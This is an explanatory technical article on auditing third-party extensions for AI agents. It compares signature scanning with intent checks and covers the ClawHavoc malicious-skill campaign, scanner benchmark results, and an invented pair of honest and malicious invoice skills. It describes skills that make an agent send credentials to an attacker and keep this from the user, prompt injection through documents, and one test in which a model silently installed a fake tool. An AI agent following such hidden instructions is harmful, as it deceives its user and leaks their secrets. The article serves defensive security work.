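# Auditing third-party extensions for AI agents by signature and by intent

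## What an agent extension contains and what an audit must decide

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out multi-step tasks by running commands, editing files and calling web services. An agent extension is a third-party package that gives an agent a new capability. Some extensions are skills, which are folders of written instructions, often with scripts. Others are tool servers, which are separate programs that provide operations the agent can call. People install both from public sites called registries, usually without knowing the author.

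An auditor examines an extension and decides whether to let it run, and with what access. The auditor can work by signature, comparing the package with known malicious files, strings and code patterns. The auditor can also work by intent, checking whether the package's instructions and behavior fit the purpose declared in its user-facing description.

Two invented skills show why signatures may not be enough. The legitimate one reads the invoices in a folder, adds up what the user owes each supplier, reads the API key for the user's accounting service (the secret string that identifies the user to that service) and sends the totals there. The malicious one has the same description, word for word, reads the same invoices and key, and calculates the same totals. But it sends them to a different address, and its instructions tell the agent not to mention this. Both skills read a credential and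 call a web address. These operations are dual-use, meaning that both legitimate and malicious packages perform them, so a check that looks only for them will flag both skills or neither.

### A skill from publication to use

Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen agent products have since adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex.

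A skill must contain only one file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a header of labelled fields, of which the Agent Skills specification requires only two, a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. The body below the header is ordinary prose with no required format. Optional folders hold scripts, reference documents, and static material such as templates. The developer Willison (2025) called the specification "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified", and the under-specification matters more to an auditor than the small size.

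The author uploads the folder to a registry, or a registry finds it by crawling public code repositories. Once a user installs it, the skill loads in stages. When the agent starts, it puts the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before any conversation), as Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* explains. These take up about 100 tokens, or word fragments, per skill. When the user asks for something, the model compares the request with those descriptions and chooses which skill applies. It reads the full body of SKILL.md only after that, and loads reference files and scripts later if the body points to them.

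When an agent runs a script, it receives the output, but the source code never enters the model's context. If the twin's transfer to the wrong address is in a script, the agent cannot see it, however capable the model is. The auditor therefore has to read the scripts' source code.

The skill then shares the agent's privileges, which on a personal machine are usually the user's own. Li and colleagues define *A* as the set of all actions open to the agent, and *D* as the subset that the skill declares in its description and optional header fields. The format does not confine the skill to *D*. Its instructions can direct the agent to do anything in *A*, so a user who approves *D* also grants the rest, *A* \ *D*. For the invoice skill, *D* is reading invoices and posting totals, while *A* includes deleting the invoices, reading every other credential on the disk, and editing the files of standing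 instructions that many agents load at startup. By editing those files, a skill can affect sessions in which nobody uses it. A single approval also carries over to every later session and to later versions of the skill.

An auditor should not rely on the allowed-tools header field, although it looks like a permission list. The specification marks it as experimental and describes its contents as "pre-approved" tools, which suggests a way to skip confirmation prompts at least as much as a limit. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies the field when it authorises tools, but Li and colleagues found that Anthropic's Agent SDK does not read it. Isolation also varies. The same SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's API but can run with full local privileges under Claude Code, which now offers optional isolation modes. An audit result therefore holds for a package in a particular setting,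 and the auditor needs to record that setting.

### Tool servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, is a common message format that lets any compliant agent use any compliant tool server. Under the July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a client program on the agent's side requests the server's list of tools, the model selects one, and the client sends the call and receives the result. Each entry in the list contains a tool's name, its description and the parameters it accepts.

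This channel is only partly narrower than a skill's prose. The model fills in parameters for listed operations instead of following a free-form procedure, but it also reads the tool descriptions, which are prose. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) reviews a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions were enough to make the client disclose WhatsApp messages without the user's approval.

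Servers can also annotate their tools with four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it reaches outside a closed domain. A missing hint defaults to the worse answer. But the server's author writes the hints, and a malicious author can mark a file-deleting tool as read-only. In a March post on the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), the protocol's maintainers write that clients must treat hints from untrusted servers as untrusted, and that anyone who needs a guarantee should get it from network controls or a sandbox. The first version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), recommended but did not require that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and the NSA found that some implementations have no means of recording human approvals.

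Some servers run on the user's machine with the user's access, but others run on the provider's, where an outside auditor may have nothing to read except the tool list. A tool's danger also depends on which other tools the agent can use. The maintainers give the example of a tool that searches email. By itself it is neither safe nor dangerous, but in a session that also takes in untrusted text and can send data out, an attacker's message could get the agent to read private mail and forward it. An audit of one server is therefore incomplete unless it considers what else the agent has connected.

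### How this differs from auditing ordinary software

A reviewer of a package from npm or PyPI (the main registries of JavaScript and Python libraries) reads code, but a skill often has none. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) presents a snapshot of 67,453 skills from ClawHub, the registry for an agent called OpenClaw, taken on 31 May 2026. Only about 10% included a code file, and about 80% had no exported file beyond the instructions. Auditing most skills in that registry therefore means reviewing instructions written in prose.

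The same prose instructions can also have different effects each time an agent follows them. The security company Trend Micro tested a malicious skill whose text steered the agent towards installing a fake command-line tool. With Claude Opus 4.5, the agent recognised the trick and stopped, but with GPT-4o it either installed the tool silently or kept prompting the user to do so. Both models are now old, and newer ones may well do better, but the same package can still produce different outcomes with different models. Testing a skill with one model therefore gives an auditor only limited evidence of what it will do with another. The outcome also depends on the user's request, and Li and colleagues point out that reading a skill's files cannot reveal everything they will elicit across all the requests users might make.

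Ordinary software can also keep instructions separate from data. A well-written program sends a database query separately from the values a user typed in, so the database cannot treat a value as a command. Skills have no such separation. When the honest invoice skill opens a supplier's PDF, the model receives the PDF's text in the same form as the skill's own instructions. If the supplier has written a command into the invoice, the model may follow it. This attack, called prompt injection, can work even when the skill's scripts have no flaws.

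Finally, Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, observes that conventional malware often has to get past a language runtime or a container, whereas a malicious skill, once installed, acts through the agent's own logged-in sessions. In the accounting service, a request from the twin would look like one from the user.

### ClawHavoc

Most of this appeared in the ClawHavoc campaign in early 2026. OpenClaw, a self-hosted agent that runs shell commands and handles files on its owner's computer, had grown popular very quickly. ClawHub accepted uploads from anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old.

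*ClawHavoc*, by Antiy CERT of the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the first malicious upload to 27 January. On 31 January seven accounts released 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account. The next day the security company Koi (2026) disclosed the campaign after auditing all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. It judged 341 malicious and attributed 335 of those to a single campaign. By 16 February the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi's count of malicious ones had reached 824. Antiy CERT reports a larger total of 1,184 malicious packages from twelve accounts, 677 of them from the most active account. The totals probably differ because Antiy counted every malicious package that had ever appeared on the registry, including removed ones, whereas Koi scanned the skills available at the time.

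The skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube summarisers, finance tools and updaters. Their documentation described a prerequisite that the user had to install first, and the prerequisite was malware. On Macs it was usually Atomic Stealer, a password-stealing program that criminals rent by the month. According to Koi, it takes:

- passwords from the system keychain, and stored data from seven browsers
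- the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet
- Telegram sessions and chat logs
- SSH keys (which open remote servers) and command histories
- files from the desktop and documents folders

One skill outside the main campaign was much simpler and nearly the same as the invoice twin. It was presented as a weather tool, but it copied the agent's configuration file, where users keep keys for paid AI services, to an outside address.

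VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines, examined one of the campaign's finance skills in *From Automation to Infection* (2026). No engine flagged the skill, and its archive contained almost no code. The harm came from what its instructions led the user to do, which VirusTotal found only when it had a language model summarise the skill's behaviour.

ClawHub responded by adding user reporting and automatic scanning of every upload. But on 17 May an account published two more skills with the same kind of false prerequisite, and Unit 42 found that the registry's checks had passed one and returned no verdict on the other.

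### Malicious, exploitable, or excessive

People who ask whether an extension is "safe" may be asking any of three things, and the answers come apart.

They may be asking whether it is malicious. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a workable definition: a malicious package does something harmful, such as stealing credentials or running code from elsewhere, and its implementation points to intentional abuse rather than an accidental bug. The twin meets this definition. Its destination alone might be a mistake or an undisclosed analytics service, but the instruction to keep quiet is hard to explain innocently.

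They may be asking whether an attacker could exploit a package that was written without harmful intent. VirusTotal found many such skills on ClawHub, with secrets written into the code, unsafe command execution or careless handling of input. The honest invoice skill is exploitable if a malicious invoice can redirect its totals.

Or they may be asking whether the package does more than its purpose needs. The NSA gives the example of the GitHub tool server. Users grant it blanket access, so its tools may read and write across public and private repositories when the job concerns only one. Such a server can be honest and competently written and still have far too much access. The honest invoice skill would have the same fault if its API key could also authorise payments. The twin fails this test too, because summarising invoices does not require a second address. An auditor can establish that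 without knowing the author's motives, so asking about purpose is useful even when the real worry is malice.

Confusing risky skills with malicious ones leads to widely different estimates of the problem. An earlier scan, which Liu and colleagues discuss, found risky patterns in 26.1% of skills but could not separate malice from developers' mistakes. Their own study confirmed malicious behaviour in 157 of 98,380 skills, or about 0.16%. Quoting 26.1% as the share of malicious skills would overstate the problem more than a hundredfold.

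What an audit must decide also depends on who runs it. A registry doesn't know what data or tools any particular user has, so it concentrates on malice. ClawHub's system, as described in The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, approves skills it classes as harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It can warn that a skill has broad access, but it cannot tell whether that access is too broad for a given office. A company can judge this because it knows which accounts its agents hold and what else they connect to. It also has reason to ask all three questions, and the NSA advises organisations with a code audit process to apply their strictest review profile to tool servers. An individual user mostly has to rely on the description and the vendor's advice to install skills only from trusted sources, but can limit a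 skill's access by using a sandbox or a separate key with fewer rights. Koc and colleagues treat trust in a skill as a relation between its declared purpose, the authority it requests and the context in which the agent operates. Of these, the registry knows least about the context.

### Measuring a check

Suppose a registry holds 1,000 packages, of which 20 are malicious. The base rate, the share of packages under review that are malicious, is 2%. A scanner flags 16 of the 20 malicious packages and 49 of the 980 good ones.

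Its recall, the share of bad packages that it flags, is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of good packages that it flags, is 49 out of 980, or 5%. Both sound respectable. But the reviewer who opens the pile of flagged packages finds 65 of them, and only 16 are malicious. That share is the precision, and here it is about 25%. The four quantities are tied together:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

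With the numbers above, this is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049), or again about 0.25. A vendor who quotes only recall omits most of what the reviewer needs to know.

All these figures also depend on which packages count as bad. If the registry also counted exploitable packages, and the 26.1% figure applied here, about 260 of the 1,000 would be bad. The scanner would still flag the same 65, so its recall could not exceed 25%.

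## Running signature and rule checks, and where they stop working

An audit usually begins with checks that don't require running the package or making judgements about it. In rule-based static analysis, a program applies fixed rules to a package's text, code and data flow, and reports every match. Some rules compare whole files, while others trace how data moves through a script. Rules that can prove more work only on packages that meet more requirements.

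### From file hashes to taint analysis

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from every byte of a file. The auditor can quickly look it up in a database of known malware. A match proves that the file is identical to one that somebody has already judged malicious. But any change to the file changes its hash, so a missing match is almost no evidence about a new file. Cisco's *Features*, which documents the company's open-source skill scanner, lists a hash lookup on VirusTotal as an optional check. The overview page, Cisco's *Skill Scanner*, describes this check as covering binary files, so it doesn't apply to a skill that consists only of prose.

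Scanners can also look up the libraries that a package's scripts install. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, another open-source scanner, which ClawHub runs on its skills, sends the libraries' names to OSV.dev, a public database of known vulnerabilities. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested six skill scanners and found that SkillSpector's lookup often drops or simplifies the version number, and so reports vulnerabilities that do not apply to the installed version.

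String and byte patterns allow for some variation. A regular expression can match a set of related strings, such as any command that downloads a script and immediately runs it. YARA, a rule language that malware analysts use, combines several strings or byte sequences with a condition, for example that two out of five must occur in the same file. SkillSpector has YARA rules for known malware, web shells (which give an attacker remote control of a server), cryptocurrency miners and hacking tools. A match shows that the package contains the text, but not that anything will run it. One scanner that Yang and colleagues tested flagged an ordinary JavaScript function declaration as dynamic code execution, and others flagged the words "system" and "policy" in harmless sentences.

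A code-structure check avoids some of these mistakes by parsing the script into a tree of calls, assignments and imports, so it can flag a call to `exec()` and ignore the word "exec" in a comment. This requires source code in a language that the scanner can parse. SkillSpector's eight code-structure rules target Python, and they rate a call to `exec()` as critical and a call that starts another program as high. A match proves that the script contains the operation but doesn't prove malice, because many honest scripts start other programs. Cisco's scanner also compares compiled Python files with the source code beside them, which can reveal that the code that will run differs from the code an auditor reads.

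If an author has encoded or encrypted part of a package, there may be no readable string to match. Statistical tests look for signs of the encoding itself. One common measure is Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the text made up of character i. English prose comes to a little over four bits per character. Base64, which writes arbitrary data with 64 symbols, can reach log₂ 64 = 6. The scanner subtracts the average for benign files from the measured value and divides by their standard deviation, and it reports files that lie far from the average. So the test needs a representative collection of benign files. An unusual value proves only that the content is unusual, and an embedded image can produce one too.

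Taint analysis is the deepest of these checks. The scanner marks data from a source, such as a credential file, and follows it through variables and function calls to see whether it can reach a sink, such as a network request. This requires code the scanner can parse and a list of sources and sinks. A path from the secret to the network is stronger evidence than a credential read and a web request in the same file, which may be unrelated. However, taint analysis cannot determine whether the recipient is entitled to the secret.

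If the invoice skills from the previous section use scripts, both scripts read an API key and send it to a web address. SkillSpector rates a flow of credentials to the network as critical, which adds 50 points, and multiplies the score by 1.3 when the package contains executable scripts. That one finding gives a score of 65 out of 100, and the scanner advises against installing anything that scores above 50. Under the published scoring, both skills fail, including the honest one. If the instructions tell the agent to send the key instead, the rule passes both skills because there is no code to trace. NVIDIA's *scanning agent skills* offers an optional language-model stage for issues that "require intent comparison", such as this one.

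All these methods also depend on being able to read the content. NVIDIA warns that SkillSpector may miss patterns in languages other than English and cannot analyse compiled code, encrypted code or text in images. Cisco's scanner reports an analyzability score, which is the share of the package's content it analysed, weighted by file size. By default it treats a score under 70% as high risk. Yang and colleagues found that the scanner could reject a harmless skill because it couldn't inspect enough of it. An auditor should take a low score as a reason to open the files by hand.

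### SkillsMetric: five kinds of evidence in one score

Most scanners add up several of these signals. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, built one with five stages and then measured which attacks it missed. The stages and their weights are:

- Pattern density (0.15): more than 50 regular expressions for dangerous commands and credential paths, adjusted for the length of the text.
- Statistical anomaly (0.20): entropy, compressibility and similar measures, compared with benign skills.
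- Taint analysis (0.30): chains in which a script reads sensitive data, transforms it and sends it out.
- Import anomaly (0.15): unusual combinations of software libraries.
- Capability mismatch (0.10): differences between what SKILL.md declares and what the code does.

The final score runs from 0 to 100. It is the weighted sum of the stage scores, plus 5 points if two stages fire and 10 points if three or more do. The statistical stage does not count towards the bonus, because encoded content tends to trigger the pattern stage as well. SkillsMetric flags any package that scores 25 or more.

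A complete taint chain earns its stage's maximum of 30 points, which is enough to cross the threshold alone. No other stage can do that. The statistical stage adds at most 20 points, and the capability check, which comes closest to testing whether a package does what it claims, adds at most 10. Chen and colleagues set the weights by hand and gave the capability check the smallest because honest authors declare their skills' capabilities too inconsistently for a fixed rule to rely heavily on those declarations as evidence of intent.

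The scanner SkillsMetric was tested on 2,000 benign skills and 266 malicious ones. Of the malicious skills, 199 were real benign skills with harmful content inserted, 50 were written from scratch, and 17 were added for particular attack types. A randomly chosen malicious skill had about a 93% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen benign one. But at the threshold of 25, SkillsMetric caught only 62.4% of the malicious skills, and the rate varied greatly with the type of attack.

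| Attack type | Caught | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 26 of 28 | 93% |
| Steganography (code hidden in other content) | 26 of 28 | 93% |
| Payload disguised with RSA arithmetic | 25 of 28 | 89% |
| Dangerous command in plain text | 24 of 29 | 83% |
| Payload disguised with XOR encoding | 13 of 19 | 68% |
| Persistent backdoor | 7 of 11 | 64% |
| Other encoded payload | 13 of 29 | 45% |
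| Execution of a binary file | 8 of 19 | 42% |
| Prompt injection | 5 of 12 | 42% |
| Remote script | 8 of 29 | 28% |
| Manipulation of the environment | 2 of 9 | 22% |
| Host destruction | 0 of 11 | 0% |

Four further types had six samples or fewer each, too few for a meaningful rate.

Host destruction means deleting the user's files or corrupting their permissions. The malicious samples did this with ordinary library functions that clean-up scripts also use, and they sent nothing over the network, imported nothing unusual and encoded nothing. Deletion commands are also too common in legitimate skills for the pattern stage to penalise them much. SkillsMetric caught prompt-injection samples only when they contained blocks of code, because instructions written purely in prose contained nothing it could score.

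The samples are too few to put much weight on the exact percentages. Five out of twelve is compatible with a true detection rate from about 15% to 72%. If the true rate were 24%, zero out of eleven would still occur about one time in twenty. I would rely more on the explanation for the host-destruction result than on its count.

The test set is also synthetic. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that inserting harmful content into an existing skill cannot reproduce how a determined attacker would disguise it, so real attacks may be harder to catch than the test cases.

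Chen and colleagues also report two different precision figures. Precision was 63.4% in a single run at the threshold of 25, but 89.4% in five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests on each in turn. Recall was almost the same in both. These percentages imply about 96 false alarms among the 2,000 benign skills in the first case and about 20 in the second. The paper does not explain the gap. Because the weights and threshold are fixed, nothing is refitted between rounds and cross-validation should have given nearly the same precision, so something else must have differed. An auditor who uses the published threshold should plan on 63.4%, though even that figure comes from a test set in which 12% of the packages were malicious.

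Chen and colleagues then scored 138,133 real skills, at 142 per second. The median score was 2.58, and 95% of skills scored below 16.77. SkillsMetric flagged 2,414 skills, or 1.75%. The researchers read the highest-scoring skills and found that most were legitimate security tools, such as penetration-testing skills and antivirus scanners. A skill for testing defences has to contain the commands that attackers use, so pattern rules give it a higher score than many real attacks.

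This scan read only the SKILL.md files, because downloading every script would have exceeded GitHub's limits. Chen and colleagues call 1.75% a lower bound on risky content because, they argue, malicious logic usually sits in scripts. In Liu and colleagues' collection, however, 84.2% of the vulnerabilities were in SKILL.md. The 1.75% is the share of skills the scan flagged. Like the 26.1% in the previous section, it is not an estimate of how many skills are malicious.

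### The same packages through six scanners

SkillsMetric was tested without other scanners for comparison. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) ran six scanners on the same 91 malicious and 50 benign packages before any agent used them.

| Scanner | What it applies | Malicious flagged (of 91) | Benign flagged (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Antivirus engines, on a zip archive of each package | 0 | 0 |
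| Cisco, static | Static analysis and YARA-style rules | 26 | 5 |
| MalBench, static | Regular expressions over instructions and scripts | 31 | 7 |
| MalBench with a model | Regular expressions and a language model | 44 | 3 |
| SkillScan with a model | Rules and a language model | 50 | 4 |
| AgentTrap's model judge | A language model (GPT-5.4-mini) reading the skill's files | 80 | 2 |

The better of the two rule scanners caught about a third of the malicious packages. The model judge caught 88% and raised fewer false alarms, although a difference of two or three false alarms means little with only 50 benign packages.

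The test put signature checks at a disadvantage. Zhuang and colleagues built 81 of the malicious packages by adding harmful steps to popular skills, so no antivirus company could have seen them before. For safety, they also pointed the attacks at inert domains and simulated recipients, which removed any known malicious address that a signature might have matched. The remaining ten packages were unsafe skills with many downloads on ClawHub, and VirusTotal missed those too. The test also favored the model judge, because the same team wrote its prompt, partly from expert analysis of plausible skill attacks. Its 88% may therefore not carry over to other packages.

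Results from other tests of Cisco's static rules were close to AgentTrap's 29% recall and 10% false-positive rate. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured 36% and 10% on nearly 8,000 skills, and Yang and colleagues measured 36% and 12% on a different collection. But the results depend heavily on the cut-off. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), which judged skills by the number of alerts, reports false-positive rates of 55% for Cisco's scanner and 82% for YARA.

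Other rule sets did not solve the problem either. ClawHub's own rule engine blocked none of the 591 benign skills in the Yang test, but it caught just 7.4% of the malicious ones, counting only outright verdicts of "malicious". A community scanner called skillscan-security caught 85% of the malicious skills but blocked half of the benign ones. SkillSpector's static rules caught 52% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17% of the benign ones.

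### Which VirusTotal?

VirusTotal scans skills with antivirus engines and now also uses a language model to describe what a skill does. "VirusTotal found nothing" may refer to either one, and the two disagreed about the ClawHavoc finance skill.

AgentTrap, MalSkillBench and *MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious agent tools, all measured the engines. *MalTool* counted a sample as malicious if at least one engine flagged it. These results don't show how well the newer model-written analysis works. Cisco's integration, by contrast, relies on a hash lookup unless the user enables file uploads.

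The engines caught 21.6% of all 3,944 malicious skills in MalSkillBench, but 87.9% of the 703 that Guo and colleagues had collected from public ClawHub repositories. Of those 703, 609 delivered malware, and the engines caught 99.3% of them. Most of these malware skills used the false-prerequisite trick also used in ClawHavoc, and two accounts had published 81% of the 703. The engines caught few of the skills that resemble the invoice twin, just 9.1% of the 33 that stole credentials and 16.7% of the 18 that sent out the user's data.

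The 99.3% also looks odd because no engine had flagged the ClawHavoc finance skill. Antivirus companies probably added signatures once the campaign became public. If so, the engines were good at recognising ClawHavoc after somebody else had found it by other means.

### Why the rules miss what they miss

A static scanner that passes a malicious skill often has no rule for what the skill does. Yang and colleagues found this in 1,120 (58%) of the 1,935 such cases they examined. One weather skill added the attacker's key to the list of keys accepted for logging in to the machine. SkillSpector has a rule for this, but Cisco's scanner did not. Maintainers can fix such gaps one at a time, but each broader rule risks more false alarms. Three other causes of missed detections are much harder to fix by writing rules.

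#### Prose carries no code pattern

A skill can ask the agent to upload a file in an ordinary English sentence that contains no command, function call or encoded text. In the Yang study, instructions in prose accounted for a quarter of the static scanners' misses. That share depends heavily on the test set. One collection has 93 malicious skills that express their attacks in natural language. Cisco's static rules caught 7.5% of them, and SkillSpector's caught 11.8%. Within a single benchmark, Guo and colleagues found that Cisco's rules caught 47% of attacks placed in code but 19% of those placed in the instructions.

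Rules can still match revealing phrases. Liu and colleagues recommend searching for instructions to keep something secret or not to consult the user. Such a rule might well catch the invoice twin, which tells the agent not to mention the second address. But it would only be matching the wording, and the same words can be innocent. One skill in the Yang study triggered an alert by telling the agent not to ask permission before moving to the third phase of a routine pipeline.

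#### Honest and malicious skills perform the same operations

Even the capability check in SkillsMetric would have trouble separating the two invoice skills, because both contact a web service and say so in their descriptions. They differ in who owns the address they contact, which a general rule cannot determine. An auditor could add the accounting service's address to a list of permitted destinations, which would work for this skill, but someone would first have to read the declared purpose and decide what belongs on the list.

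Yang and colleagues found that a skillscan-security rule for undeclared network access fired on 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of benign ones. Ignoring the rule lets attacks through, but blocking every skill that triggers it would reject more than a quarter of the benign ones. In another 310 of the 1,935 misses, a scanner reported the malicious behaviour but rated it too low to block the skill. Raising the rating would help little when the same finding is common in benign skills.

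Three static scanners also wrongly blocked benign skills, and nearly half of the analysed findings behind those blocks concerned access to credentials or local settings. One blocked skill, ClawCall, makes phone calls on the user's behalf. It was flagged for sending an API key to the service that had issued it, which is how most web services identify their customers.

#### A missing safeguard leaves nothing to match

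Suppose a third invoice skill pays bills instead of adding them up. A careful version has an approval gate, a line telling the agent to show the user the amount and wait for agreement before paying. A careless version is dangerous because it lacks that line, but it contains no suspicious text that the careful version doesn't also contain.

A rule can detect that something is missing if the format specifies where it should be. SkillSpector can report that a package has no permissions field, for example. But an approval gate has no fixed place, and whether a skill needs one depends on what the skill does. A search for the word "confirm" could pass a skill that confirms the file name and then makes a payment without asking, and it could fail a skill that never spends money. To find the fault, the auditor has to work out which actions are consequential and then check whether every route to them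 requires a person's approval. Zhuang and colleagues cite an audit in which experts examined 541 real skills and found at least one serious risk in 301, with missing approval gates among the types of risk.

### What signatures are still good for

Rule checks are fast and cost almost nothing to run. On Yang and colleagues' machine, ClawHub's engine took 0.05 seconds per skill, SkillSpector's static mode 1 second, Cisco's 4 seconds, and skillscan-security, the slowest, 25 seconds. The fastest configuration with a language model took 20.5 seconds and added model fees. At the speed Chen and colleagues report, SkillsMetric can check the instruction files of 138,133 skills in about 16 minutes, so a registry can repeat the scan whenever its rules change.

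The checks also give the same result whenever the package, rules and settings are the same, so a second auditor can verify the first one's work. Yang and colleagues rebuilt ClawHub's engine from its source code and reran it on six skills whose reports were public. All six got the original decision and the same supporting findings. The exceptions are lookups in outside databases. OSV.dev and the antivirus engines change from day to day, so an auditor who uses them should note the date.

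A hit is also easy to explain. SkillSpector reports the rule, the file, the line number and the matching text, so the auditor can check the line, the package's author can dispute the hit, and anyone who thinks the rule is wrong can read it.

Signatures mainly recognise malware that is already known, and they rarely raise false alarms. In MalSkillBench, the antivirus engines wrongly flagged only 4 of 4,000 benign skills. Signatures may be exactly the check a registry needs when it faces another wave of copies from a known campaign. They offer much less protection against someone who knows the check is there. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*, 2026 tests showed that an author who adapts a malicious package can usually evade static scanners.

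A match is therefore much stronger evidence than a clean result. The registry from the previous section has 20 malicious packages among 1,000. If the antivirus engines performed there as they did across MalSkillBench, they would flag about five packages, four of them malicious, and an auditor would have good reason to block all five pending a closer look. The other 995 would pass, including about 16 malicious ones. The share of malicious packages would fall only from 2% before the scan to 1.6% among those that passed.

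## What checking an extension's intent requires

Rule checks could not separate the two invoice skills because both perform the same operations. To tell them apart, an auditor has to ask what the operations are for. Semantic validation, or intent-level validation, compares a package with its declared purpose.

The auditor has to infer the author's intent from how the parts of the package fit together, because it isn't stated there. In a typical finding, a script sends the user's totals to an address it has no reason to contact for the described task. The auditor can refuse the package on that basis, whatever the motive.

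### What the auditor compares

The comparison has six parts:

- the declared purpose
- the instructions to the agent, in the body of SKILL.md or in a server's tool descriptions
- the behaviour of the code
- the permissions the package requests, including the rights attached to any key it uses
- the destinations of the data
- the safeguards the author promises, such as "read-only" or "asks before sending"

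Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, define part of this comparison formally. Let Φ stand for a tool's functions and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, such as changed files or transmitted data. The description claims some of each, and the code actually produces some of each. The tool is inconsistent if

Φ(claimed) ≠ Φ(actual), or Ψ(actual) ⊈ Ψ(claimed)

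A tool's functions must match its description, so a tool that does less than described is inconsistent too. Effects count against a tool only when they go beyond what the author disclosed. One example is a weather tool that also stores the city the user asked about, updates a profile of the user and reports the query to an analytics service. Even if its forecasts are good, these undisclosed effects make it inconsistent.

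The auditor must also decide which text counts as the description. *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a skill's code with the whole of SKILL.md. By that standard, the malicious invoice skill could declare its destination in the instructions to the agent, which few users read. An auditor who wants to protect the user should compare everything else in the skill, including those instructions, with the text the user sees.

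A skill's description doesn't have to list every detail of its code. He et al. call a skill inconsistent if its code involves a credential, outside party, system permission or storage location that no declared capability covers. They also call it inconsistent if data or control crosses a security boundary in a way the description doesn't cover, for example from a local secret to an outside server. If the description says that a skill writes a report and the code writes it to `output/report.json`, the description is less detailed than the code but still consistent with it. Fixing the list of relevant operations beforehand helps avoid false alarms. When He et al. removed their list of 11 categories from SkillScope, their checking tool, its false alarms on 300 skills rose from 5 to 13.

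### Five tests on the invoice skills

The auditor should write down the declared purpose before opening the scripts, because someone who has already read the code can easily stretch the purpose to fit it. The auditor should then list what the package does, with the file and line for each operation.

*SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how much a skill's purpose matters. A small language model first infers the skill's goal and the capabilities that goal would normally require, then judges whether the observed behaviour is necessary. The system missed 3.9% of the malicious skills in one benchmark with the inference step and 70.8% without it, because the model then had nothing to compare the behaviour with. Removing the step also made false alarms rarer.

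#### Does the purpose need each operation?

For each operation, the auditor asks whether the package could do its declared job without that operation. This test works best when the job is narrow. Liu and colleagues found a calculator skill whose script gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine. Arithmetic doesn't need a network connection, so the auditor can reject that skill without knowing who it connects to.

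Both invoice skills read invoices, add up totals, read an API key and make a web request. The declared purpose needs all four operations, so both skills pass.

#### Does data go only where the purpose implies?

The auditor traces each piece of data to the address that receives it and finds out who controls that address. For the invoice skills, this means comparing the address in the request with the one in the accounting service's own documentation. A reassuring label in the code is not evidence of who receives the data. Liu and colleagues describe a workflow skill that sent stolen credentials to an endpoint presented as "analytics".

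The honest skill passes even if its description omits the exact address, because a skill that posts totals to an accounting service has to contact that service. The twin fails because it sends the totals and the API key to a stranger. Liu and colleagues found a real skill with the same fault. It sent email, as its name suggested, but secretly copied every message to an attacker.

#### Do the author's claims hold?

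Authors often claim that a package is "read-only" or "runs locally". An auditor can refute such a claim by finding one operation that contradicts it, but to confirm it they must check every path through the code, including any other programs it starts. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a tool that supposedly only searches for files also changes the folder's permissions so that every user of the machine can alter its contents.

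Suppose the description shared by the invoice skills also says that they never change the invoices. Neither skill changes them, so the test doesn't separate the two. If the description instead said that data goes only to the user's accounting service, the twin would fail. The test therefore works only if the author makes a claim specific enough to check. Semia, a tool that translates skills into logical facts, has a fixed rule for contradictions of this kind.

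#### Does the package hide anything from the user?

Liu and colleagues found hidden features in 115 of their 157 malicious skills, meaning behaviour that two reviewers agreed a reader could not infer from the skill's public documentation. Undocumented network addresses made up 47.2% of these features, and behaviour triggered only under certain conditions made up 18.4%. Others included obfuscated code and instructions inside comments.

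Leaving something out is different from concealing it. An honest author may forget to mention a log file, but the twin fails this test because of its secrecy instruction. A pass means much less than a failure, because the twin would do the same harm without that instruction, and 42 of the 157 malicious skills had no hidden feature by Liu and colleagues' definition.

#### Does a consequential action lack an approval gate?

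The auditor lists the actions that spend money, delete data, publish something or send private information, and looks for a gate before each one. The auditor should not excuse a missing gate by appealing broadly to the extension's purpose. Similarly, for critical risks such as bypassing approval, Ou and colleagues' system requires evidence that addresses the particular risk.

Neither invoice skill asks for confirmation before it sends the totals. Whether that is acceptable depends on how easily the user could correct a wrong entry in the accounts, and the answer is the same for both skills when judged by their declared purpose. Adding a confirmation prompt to the twin might not help unless the prompt shows the recipient, because a user who sees only "Send the totals now?" will probably agree.

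| Test | Honest skill | Malicious twin | Separates them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The purpose needs each operation | Pass | Pass | No |
| Data goes only where the purpose implies | Pass | Fail | Yes |
| The claim not to change invoices holds | Pass | Pass | No |
| Nothing is hidden from the user | Pass | Fail | Yes |
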